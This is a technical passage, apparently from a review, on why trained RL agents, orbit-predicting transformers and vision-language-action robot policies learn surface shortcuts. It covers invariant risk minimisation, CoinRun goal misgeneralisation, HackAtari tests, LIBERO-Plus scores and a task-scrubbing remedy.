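Song and colleagues describe an observation as *h*(*f*(*s*), *g*_θ(*s*)), where *s* is the underlying state of the game. The function *f* produces features that mean the same thing in every level, *g*_θ produces features whose meaning changes with the level θ, and *h* combines them. In a simple linear control problem with only one level, a policy can take any share α of its information from *f* and the rest from *g*_θ without changing its reward. For a one-step version, they prove that gradient descent cannot remove the level-specific part.

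In their experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs, so quadrupling those inputs would roughly double the gap. Adding linear layers to the policy network reduced the gap, even though it did not expand the set of policies the network could represent. But Hermann and colleagues found more shortcut bias in deeper networks, so depth does not always help. The reward can also leave the goal ambiguous. If a coin is always on the right, an agent earns the same reward for heading towards the coin as for heading right.

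### What several environments can identify

Training on many levels helps if a cue's meaning changes between them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) builds a training objective on this idea. In its example, green pasture appears in 80 per cent of the cow pictures from one country and 90 per cent of those from another. The difference shows that the link between pasture and cows is unstable, but shuffling the two sets together hides it and leaves pasture as just a useful predictor.

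A numerical example from the same paper resembles the brake light. A cause *X*₁ helps determine *Y*, the quantity to predict, and *Y* in turn produces an effect *X*₂:

*Y* = *X*₁ + noise with variance σ²

*X*₂ = *Y* + noise with variance 1

The best linear prediction from both variables gives *X*₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 10/11 in an environment where σ² = 10 and 20/21 where σ² = 20. The best prediction from *X*₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. If someone interferes with *X*₂, only the rule that uses *X*₁ alone still works.

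The shortcut has much lower training error here than the intended rule. The intended rule uses *X*₁ alone and has mean squared errors of 10 and 20 in the two environments, while the shortcut uses both variables and has errors of 10/11 and 20/21.

Invariant risk minimisation therefore adds a constraint. Let Φ be a function that turns the input into features, let *w* be a predictor that uses those features, and let *R*ᵉ be the average error in environment *e*. The aim is to

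minimise Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ), subject to *w* being the best predictor for Φ in every environment.

This is hard to compute, so the practical version lets Φ output the prediction itself, makes *w* a single number that scales it, and minimises

Σₑ [ *R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇*R*ᵉ(*w*Φ)‖² ]

with the gradient taken with respect to *w* at *w* = 1. The second term is a penalty, and λ sets its strength. It is positive whenever scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment. No rescaling improves the prediction from *X*₁. A prediction from *X*₂ alone needs a factor of 20/21 in one environment and 40/41 in the other, so it always incurs a penalty.

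The method cannot distinguish a cue from the intended rule if the cue works the same way in every training environment. If the left-hand camera filmed only the spoon task, "left means spoon" is as invariant as the intended rule. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that in a linear model, the method is certain to find the intended rule if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. A hundred such dimensions would call for at least 101 environments. With fewer, a predictor that uses only unstable features can have a lower training error than the best invariant one.

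The practical results were disappointing too. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on invariant risk minimisation, compared it and other specialised methods with carefully tuned ordinary training. When tested on kinds of images absent from training, no method beat ordinary training by a significant margin under equal conditions, though the researchers did not claim that none ever could do so. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) collects results from their benchmark, DomainBed, for six datasets. Average accuracy was 70.9 per cent for ordinary training, 70.6 for invariant risk minimisation and 71.8 for CORAL, another specialised method.

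*ERM++* (2023) then reported that still better tuning put ordinary training ahead of all recent methods on the benchmark. Newer comparisons are more mixed. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training averages 83.8 per cent on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Invariant risk minimisation, the original penalty, scores lower at 81.1, but two later methods, Fishr and SAGM, reach 85.5 and 86.4. Some specialised methods may therefore gain two or three points over ordinary training, though these results are for image classification rather than robot control.

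### What a sufficiently general agent must have learned

A different line of theory works out what an agent's success implies. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision after learning how its environment has changed. The changes, called local interventions, set or transform a variable without regard to the others, as when someone moves an object or switches on a lamp. The agent must do nearly as well as possible after every such change and every random mixture of them.

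Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, optimal decisions determine the full causal model of everything that affects the outcome. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the recovered model may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

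An invented example shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. An agent bets on whether an object is behind the left or the right door. The experimenters announce that they will put the object on the right with probability *m* and otherwise leave it alone. If it is normally on the left with probability *q*, betting left is best as long as (1 − *m*)*q* > 1/2. An agent that switches its bet at *m* = 0.375 therefore reveals that *q* = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Repeating the test with a lamp held on and then off would show whether the lamp affects where the object is.

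The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environment in any way that affects the outcome. This assumption suits diagnosis or classification but not a robot arm, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. The theorem also requires the agent to be robust to changes in every relevant variable, including ones it cannot observe. The soup controller failed when the basket moved five centimetres, so we cannot infer from the theorem that it contains a causal model.

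The theorem also does not show that training will produce such an agent. The same correlation between a light and braking can arise whether the light causes the braking or the reverse. If the training data do not determine the direction of causation, no method can learn it from them without further assumptions.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents whose actions do change the environment. They assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, fixed rules of change, and an agent that observes the state completely. The agent must handle goals made up of as many as *n* steps in sequence, as well as choices between such goals. Its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability *P* that any given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

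√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Its first action shows which one is more likely to succeed, and many such choices narrow down the probability. With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. For a rare event with *P* = 0.001, the bound at 101 steps is about 0.005, five times the probability, so a competent agent may know very little about rare accidents.

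Richens and colleagues prove that one can recover nothing about these probabilities from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if that policy is optimal. The theorem also concerns new goals in a familiar environment. Coping with a changed environment takes more causal knowledge, because an agent can plan in a familiar one without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other.

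In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, even agents that failed completely at some goals yielded a fairly accurate model. The average error was smaller for agents that could handle longer goals, much as the theorem predicts.

These results support Marcus's view that reliable behaviour requires an internal model, at least under their assumptions. They are also consistent with Sutton's view that nobody has to build the model in by hand.

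### From a recoverable model to a readable one

Richens and Everitt suggest that an "interpretable causal model" can always be extracted from a sufficiently capable and robust controller, but they leave efficient ways to extract it to future work. Their proof requires the agent's decisions under interventions on all the relevant variables, so the experimenter must already know what those variables are, and the recovered model is readable because it is expressed in them.

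Size is another obstacle. A complete table for 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, which a person could check, but a kitchen described by 30 true-or-false facts has more than a billion states. A robot that works from camera images also lacks the complete view of the state that the 2025 theorem assumes.

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but does not show that the agent uses it to plan. Their procedure extracts the model from the agent's choices without using its weights, so it does not locate the model inside the network. An engineer could correct a wrong probability in the extracted table, but this would not change the robot's behavior.

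## Experiments in games and synthetic worlds

The theory shows that a policy can fit its training data by relying on a surface cue, but only experiments can show whether trained policies do so. Video games and simulations suit such experiments because the experimenter controls everything in them. In most of these studies, researchers train a policy until it does well, change one feature that should not matter or that makes the task easier, and test the policy without further training. Since nothing else has changed, a large drop in the score must come from that change. If the change made the task easier, added difficulty cannot explain the drop.

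In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) argue that only altering the game will expose a shortcut. A saliency map shows where a network's information comes from, but not how the network uses it. For example, the map for a Pong agent that tracks its opponent's paddle also highlights the ball.

### The coin at the end of the level

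CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues used the game to study overfitting in the classical sense. They trained agents on a fixed set of levels and tested them on new ones from the same generator. The gap between training and test scores shrank as the number of training levels grew.

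However, training on more levels of the same kind does not remove a shortcut. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin always lay against the wall at the right end. They then moved the coin to a random place the character could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), describes the same failure in an agent trained on 100,000 levels.

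Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from capability failure, where the agent gets stuck or dies. The distinction matters for safety because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

Running to the end is consistent with at least two rules, "move right" and "go to the wall". To separate them, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it carried on through it, so the policy had learned to move right. Training also produced a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall and hardly changed when the coin was removed from view, so someone inspecting the critic would have wrongly concluded that the agent was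 trying to reach the wall.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much better at collecting it away from its usual position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. The theory predicts this when a few examples break the correlation between a cue and the right action.

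Other tasks needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then tried placing the cheese anywhere within a larger region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, which left unclear whether the goal was defined by colour or shape. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of the trials that counted.

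A cue can also mislead an agent when it is part of the task. In one game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

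*CoinRun* also claims a remedy, an agent that keeps learning in the test levels without any reward information. This relaxes the usual rule against further training during testing, but a robot in use could also learn from what it sees without being told whether it has succeeded.

These experiments are several years old and used small networks trained from scratch on a single game. But they are still the clearest demonstration that a correct reward does not guarantee that a network learns the intended goal.

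### Easier versions of Atari games

In CoinRun, the experimenters built the coincidence into the training levels. Blüml and colleagues instead looked for shortcuts in standard Atari games, which researchers have long used to compare reinforcement-learning methods. Their software, HackAtari, changes a game by overwriting parts of its memory while it runs. It can recolour an object, stop the traffic or remove the enemies without changing the rest of the game.

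The researchers tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. Six of the algorithms learned from pixels: DQN, its variants C51, M-DQN and i-DQN, and two others, PPO and IMPALA. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. In a separate study, people recruited online practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation for 15. After exclusions, 128 players remained across 15 games.

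The table gives typical scores before and after the change for two of the algorithms and for the human players.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
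| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms Pacman: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The most striking case is Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a road. DQN, C51 and i-DQN scored between 27 and 33 on the original game, but all three scored 0 when the traffic was stopped and the chicken only had to walk across.

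Human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms Pacman, where Blüml and colleagues suspect fatigue. IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. The study measures performance relative to random play, which can give odd results. One of those 10 games appears to be Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62 while the score for random play rose from 63 to 90.

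Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of the full image. Colour changes barely affected them, as one would expect. One type, based on decision trees, lost less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games. But gameplay changes still caused large drops, and every object-based agent scored 0 in the safe version of Kangaroo. Explicit objects therefore removed only one class of surface cue.

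A score of zero in Kangaroo without monkeys does not necessarily reveal a shortcut, because the game gives points for punching monkeys and removing them also removes a legitimate source of reward. In *HackAtari*, an earlier study of nine game variations, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained some PPO agents directly on each variation as a control. In seven cases, these agents did much better than agents trained on the original game, which shows that the algorithm could learn the altered task. In the safe versions of Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, however, even the agents trained on the variation scored 0, probably because the reward was too hard to find by trial and error.

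The comparison with people has weaknesses too. The players always tried the variation last, after almost half an hour of practice, and unlike the agents, they could keep learning while they played it. Each game had only eight or nine players on average, and their scores varied widely. In the easier version of Frostbite, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1,369 to 15,306. The players were also beginners. In Space Invaders, all five pixel-based agents tested still outscored them after the change, although DQN had lost most of its original score.

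More generally, these experiments cannot show what share of real tasks would cause similar failures. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations for the human study partly because most agents did badly on them. Some of the other variations had little effect or even helped. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, DQN's score roughly quadrupled and IMPALA's rose more than fivefold. The drops show that particular policies depended on particular features, but to estimate how common such failures are, someone would have to sample the changes that a system meets in use.

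### Predicting orbits without the force law

A model that never chooses an action could also predict well for the wrong reasons. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used simulated planets to test whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law of gravity that explains them. This would be like the step from Kepler, who described the shape of planetary orbits, to Newton, who explained them with a law that also applies to other problems.

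Researchers trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

To find out what else it had learned, they developed a test called an inductive bias probe, which infers a model's assumptions from how it generalises from a few examples. The board game Othello is a simple case because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They assign each board a 0 or a 1 at random, train the model briefly on 100 labelled sequences, and check how it labels other sequences. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. If the model represents a game by its board, it should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the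 same board.

Let *x* and *x*′ be two sequences, let φ(*x*) be the board that *x* leads to, and let *m* be the model after this brief training. The probe measures two quantities, averaged over the sets of labels:

*R* = P( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′) )

*D* = 1 − P( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′) )

*R* is high if the model treats identical boards alike, and *D* is high if it tells different boards apart. A model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect *R* but fails on *D*. The researchers rescale both so that 0 means no information about the board and 1 means a perfect score.

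A transformer trained on Othello games chose legal moves about 90 per cent of the time, but it scored only 0.70 on *R* and 0.62 on *D*, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for an untrained transformer. Training on complete games therefore did not make the network more likely to use the board for new tasks. Training lowered *D* in all five types of network tested. One reason is that the networks tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reproduce the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

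For the planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the probe compares the network with a reference model that receives this state directly. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The researchers then trained it to predict the force on each planet and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits, to summarise its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned

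*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

which does not involve distance at all. Five samples gave five different formulas. The reference model led to the correct law every time.

In these simulations, a planet's own mass has no effect on its orbit, so the positions do not reveal it, which could explain why the network's formula was wrong. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses and gave it two correct answers from each test sequence, which made it easier to infer anything that stays constant, and the formula was still wrong. In another test, they scaled the forces within each solar system so that the largest was always 1, and the predictions remained poor.

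As its inventors acknowledge, the probe can only compare a model with a candidate that the experimenter has specified, so a low score does not show what the model uses instead. The probe also measures how readily a network applies the state to a new task, not whether the network contains that information.

### Why the orbit model missed the law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept the result but attribute it to choices in the network's design. The first was how to encode positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own set of initially random numbers. Neighbouring bins therefore started with no more in common than distant ones, and the network had to learn the geometry of space from the data.

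The network learned this geometry only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to read the coordinates off the trained network's encoding, and recovered about 86 per cent of the variation. Points on a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds. A network that cannot work out distances accurately has little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

In small experiments with sine waves, the researchers measured how the encoding improves with more data. If *V* is the number of bins, *D* the number of training positions and *R*² the share of variation recovered, then

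1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and offsetting that takes about 2.2 times as much data. At larger scales, extra data helped less than these ratios suggest, but using far fewer bins still helped a great deal. Another solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well, but Liu and colleagues report that it does better when training includes noisy inputs, which teach the network to handle its own small errors.

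These changes produced a network that fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. To get forces, Liu and colleagues also had to limit how far back the network could look. The reason becomes clear from the equation of motion. For a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*) Δ*t*²

where *r* is now its position relative to the sun and *a* its acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue along it. A network that sees only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration to predict the third. Liu and colleagues report that restricting the network in this way led it to represent Newtonian forces.

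This is evidence that modest built-in structure can help. The researchers didn't give the network the law of gravity, but they knew that the motion depends only on the recent past and which law they hoped to find. When given a long history, the same kind of network predicts orbits by a different rule that fits the data just as well. Someone studying an unfamiliar system might not know which design to choose.

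### Unfamiliar games and pretrained systems

The Atari agents and the orbit model started from random weights and learned one game or one kind of sequence. Large pretrained systems have since done much better at adapting to new games. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests systems on games they have not seen before and whose rules they must discover. People can solve all the games. According to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score by a leading model at the launch in March was 0.50 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September.

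The last figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness is the fairest basis for comparing models from different companies. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. How a system stores and retrieves its observations can therefore greatly affect its score, even when the model's weights stay the same.

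Such systems differ from the Atari agents in two relevant ways. Their pretraining covers a huge range of material, including descriptions of many games, so a cue that happens to work in one game is less likely to dominate what they learn. They can also reason in several steps while they play. They can try an action, observe the result, infer a possible rule and test it, without any change to their weights. An Atari agent of the kind that Blüml and colleagues tested typically receives the last four frames and outputs a move. If the traffic has stopped and its usual rule no longer works, it has no record of earlier attempts to help it work out a new one.

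The title of the study by Blüml and colleagues is therefore too broad to describe current AI, although the study's results still hold for policies trained on the pixels of a single game. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for shortcuts in the same way, because it does not train a system on one version of a game and then change a single feature. A high score shows that a system can work out new rules from experience, but the same system could still rely on a surface cue in a task it has practised heavily. The soup controller also starts from a pretrained network, but it acts without first testing a guess about where the basket has gone.

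## Experiments with robot policies

An Atari agent receives only the screen image as input. A VLA also receives an instruction, so researchers can test whether it follows the instruction when the scene suggests a different task. Xing and colleagues ran such a test in SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates scenes from two parts of the pooled robot data. The three policies that went for a coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel failed this test.

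The test showed that the policies did the wrong task, but Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which specific features of the scene caused this in such a large collection. For their controlled experiments, they built small datasets and chose the camera angle as the cue.

### Tying tasks to camera angles

In simulation, the researchers used LIBERO tasks in which an arm has to pick up an object from different positions. They made two sub-datasets, each pairing a different set of object positions with a different range of camera angles. After training a policy on both, they swapped the pairings to test it. A policy that relies on the camera angle will then reach for the object position that went with that angle in training. The researchers recorded how often the policy succeeded and gave it a shortcut score for its tendency to do the wrong task.

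The experiments varied the width of each range of angles, the distance between the two ranges, the number of object positions and whether the two sets of positions were intermingled. They tested three policies. Diffusion Policy receives images but no instructions. MiniVLA is a VLA with fewer than a billion parameters, and π0 is a stronger VLA that the company Physical Intelligence had already trained on large robot datasets.

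The policies relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded on the swapped pairings when the sub-datasets had little variety within them and a wide gap between them. More variety or a narrower gap produced some successes. The policies stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one. Extra object positions did not help Diffusion Policy, probably because it had no instruction to show which parts of the image mattered.

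Adding viewpoints can also make a policy generalize worse if each viewpoint is tied to one task. MiniVLA learned ten tasks filmed from two viewpoints in one experiment and from ten viewpoints, one per task, in another. The change raised the mutual information between viewpoint and task from 1 bit to about 3.3, enough to identify the task from the viewpoint alone. MiniVLA's success rate fell to zero when the pairings of task and viewpoint were swapped. A laboratory that moved its camera each time it started a new task would have the same problem, however many viewpoints it collected.

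Xing and colleagues then tested π0 on a real arm with two cameras. They filmed demonstrations with one object from the first camera and with another object from the second. They fine-tuned π0 on these recordings, continuing its training on a small new dataset. When they gave it the instruction for the second object with the first camera's view, it carried out the task for the first object. Across the swapped pairings of instruction and camera, its shortcut score was 0.6 and its success rate was 0.2.

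They next added demonstrations with a third object, a piece of paper to put in a basket, filmed from both cameras. The shortcut score fell to 0 and the success rate rose to 0.75. Each camera now showed two tasks, so the view alone no longer determined the action. π0 could still have fitted every demonstration by following the instruction when it mentioned paper and otherwise going by the camera. It is encouraging that π0 did not learn this mixed rule.

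In another version, the researchers achieved a similar improvement without more recordings by using an image generator to redraw the original demonstrations from the other camera's position. The shortcut score fell to 0.15 and the success rate rose to 0.55. In a separate real-robot test, digitally swapping objects between scenes lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that these physical experiments were small.

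### Changing the scenes in a standard benchmark

Two other groups looked for shortcuts that policies learn from LIBERO's own demonstrations. In the standard LIBERO test, the instructions, objects and backgrounds are the same as in training, and the objects' positions differ so little that a person would hardly notice. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes and tested three VLAs: OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5. All three had succeeded in over 90 per cent of standard trials. When the researchers moved the objects or changed the task slightly, success rates fell to or near zero in most cases.

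OpenVLA and π0 failed completely when an object was moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator. The more broadly trained π0.5 kept some of its ability up to about 0.4 units. On one group of tasks with changed positions, it succeeded in 38 per cent of trials, while the other two succeeded in none.

Zhou and colleagues also describe individual runs. In one task, the instruction was to put the salad dressing in the basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the gripper closed on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters, the arm made nearly the same movements as before.

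Closing on air is strong evidence that the policy did not check whether the object was there. The response to the nonsense instruction is less informative, because no action is correct for "xxx" and nobody had trained the policy to refuse. A person who received a garbled order at a familiar workstation might also carry on with the usual job. Replacing one sensible instruction with another is a more informative test.

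*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested policies with changed instructions, such as asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training instruction had asked for the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the original object. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well as with the original one on one group of tasks and much worse only on the group with long tasks.

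Their benchmark contains 10,030 altered tasks with seven kinds of change: camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, image noise and the layout of objects. In the worst cases, success rates dropped from about 95 per cent to below 30. The success rate of π0 dropped from 94.2 per cent to 15.8 with a different camera viewpoint and to 6.6 with a different starting pose, but only to 79.6 with different lighting. Rewording the instruction had the second-smallest effect on average, but this doesn't show that the policies understood the instructions, since a policy that ignores its instruction will also cope with new wording.

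Some of these failures may not involve a shortcut. The camera is sometimes moved by up to 75 degrees around the scene or to as much as twice its original distance. A policy trained with one fixed camera has had no chance to learn how the image relates to the table from other viewpoints, so it can fail without relying on a misleading cue. Moving the object while keeping the camera still is a clearer test for shortcuts. Several models performed well with extra objects in the scene but badly when the target moved, which suggests that they had learned where it usually stood.

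The choice of sensors also matters. Under changes to the main camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7 per cent of trials with a wrist camera and 16.8 per cent without one. A wrist camera moves with the robot's hand, so it shows where the object is relative to the gripper regardless of where the main camera is. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of trials.

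They also tested OpenVLA-OFT with changes combined in pairs. Two changes that each leave 80 per cent of the original success rate would together leave 64 per cent if their effects were independent. The results were consistently worse than this kind of calculation predicts. Tests that alter one thing at a time may therefore overestimate how well a policy will do in a real room, where several things differ at once.

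### LIBERO-Plus scores since then

Newer policies do much better on LIBERO-Plus, but some of the scores come from policies that trained on altered scenes and so had already practised similar changes. These scores are not directly comparable with those of policies trained only on standard LIBERO, which have to cope with changes that their LIBERO demonstrations did not prepare them for.

*SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 policies trained only on standard LIBERO. The paper's own policy has the highest total, 78.4 per cent. It receives a video of recent events as well as the current images, and it describes the current step in a sentence before it produces movements. Fei and colleagues instead fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, and its total rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent.

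The table gives success rates in per cent. The first four columns of figures are for policies trained on standard LIBERO only.

| Kind of change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | MemoryVLA++ | SimpleMemVLA | OpenVLA-OFT trained on altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8 | 55.6 | 36.4 | 76.9 | 92.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0 | 21.7 | 68.9 | 68.4 | 30.3 |
| Wording of instruction | 58.8 | 81.0 | 88.7 | 68.6 | 85.8 |
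| Lighting | 85.0 | 92.7 | 93.8 | 96.4 | 94.9 |
| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 96.8 | 93.9 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 63.5 | 74.2 | 89.3 |
| Layout of objects | 68.9 | 68.7 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 77.6 |
| Total | 53.6 | 67.9 | 73.1 | 78.4 | 79.5 |

Training on altered scenes nearly solved the camera problem but hardly helped with the robot's starting pose. Without such training, SimpleMemVLA and MemoryVLA++ scored more than twice as high on starting poses as the model trained this way. Both use information from earlier in the run, but the policies also differ in other ways, so the higher scores may not be due to memory. A newer policy can therefore be much more robust without seeing more varied LIBERO scenes, although the best one here still fails about a fifth of the altered tasks.

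Small differences between totals mean little, because papers report different scores for the same policy. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.3 per cent for FlowMem, another policy trained only on standard LIBERO. It gives an older policy, MemoryVLA, 55.0 per cent, whereas Yin and colleagues give it 70.2. *MemoryVLA++* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.7 per cent for MemoryVLA's successor, compared with 73.1 in the table. Different training data could explain that gap, so the higher figure does not establish a new best score for standard training.

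### Why the same data can produce different shortcuts

The rule a policy learns depends on the network as well as the data, and Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) show how much the network can matter in robots in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They repeated the camera-angle experiment by training seven VLAs on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. They then swapped the viewpoints and counted a shortcut whenever the gripper first closed nearer the wrong bowl.

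When the viewpoints differed most, π0 took the shortcut in 99 per cent of swapped trials and π0.5 in all of them. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never took it. The researchers then replaced SmolVLA's backbone, its pretrained image-and-text network, and kept the rest of the design. Most replacements made shortcuts more common. The backbone with the best average score on general image-and-text benchmarks still produced a policy with a high shortcut rate, so those benchmarks are a poor predictor of shortcuts.

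SmolVLA also did poorly on the swapped trials, succeeding in only 10 per cent of them, even though it never went for the wrong bowl. A low success rate under changed conditions is therefore not enough to show that a policy has learned a shortcut.

To find out where the shortcut arises, Gerigk and colleagues looked at the activations that each model uses to choose its movements. Let *h* be these activations in a swapped trial. Let *c*_task be their average in training for the task in the instruction, and *c*_cue their average for the task that went with the current camera angle. The researchers define the action margin as

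*m* = (‖*h* − *c*_task‖ − ‖*h* − *c*_cue‖) / ‖*c*_task − *c*_cue‖

The margin is −1 if the activations match the instructed task exactly and +1 if they match the task suggested by the camera. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, models with higher margins took the shortcut more often (rank correlation 0.83). Computing the margin requires only the first image of each run, so a developer can estimate the risk without moving a robot, but must first decide which cue to test.

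They then masked attention, the mechanism by which one part of the network draws information from another. One layer at a time, they blocked the part that produces movements from drawing on the image or the instruction, and measured how the margin changed. If masking the image lowers the margin, the image was pushing the policy towards the shortcut.

In the three models examined this way, the image pushed the policy towards the shortcut in early layers. In SmolVLA, information from the instruction largely reversed this push in later layers. In models prone to shortcuts, the instruction countered it only weakly or even added to it. A policy can therefore be influenced by a misleading cue in early layers and still act correctly if the instruction has enough influence in later ones.

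### Making the visual cue unreliable

Gerigk and colleagues used this finding to design task scrubbing, an adversarial remedy in which two parts of the system train against each other.

A VLA first converts its camera images into lists of numbers called visual tokens. Task scrubbing averages these tokens and passes the result to a small added network, the classifier, which tries to identify the task from the images alone. Training improves the classifier in the usual way, by adjusting its weights to reduce its error. When the same correction signal passes back into the visual part of the VLA, the method reverses its sign. The visual part then changes in whatever direction makes the classifier worse. The total error is

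*L* = *L*_action + *w* *L*_task

where *L*_action measures how far the policy's movements are from the demonstrated ones, *L*_task is the classifier's error, and *w* sets the strength of the added signal. The sign reversal applies only to the visual part.

The classifier keeps detecting signs of the task in the images, and the visual part of the policy keeps changing how it represents them. The part that produces movements cannot rely on this changing signal. The instruction identifies the task just as well and stays the same, so it becomes easier to use. The classifier is not needed after training.

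The table shows results for the largest viewpoint difference, as percentages averaged over three training runs. "SmolVLA with older backbone" uses an earlier version of the same image-and-text network.

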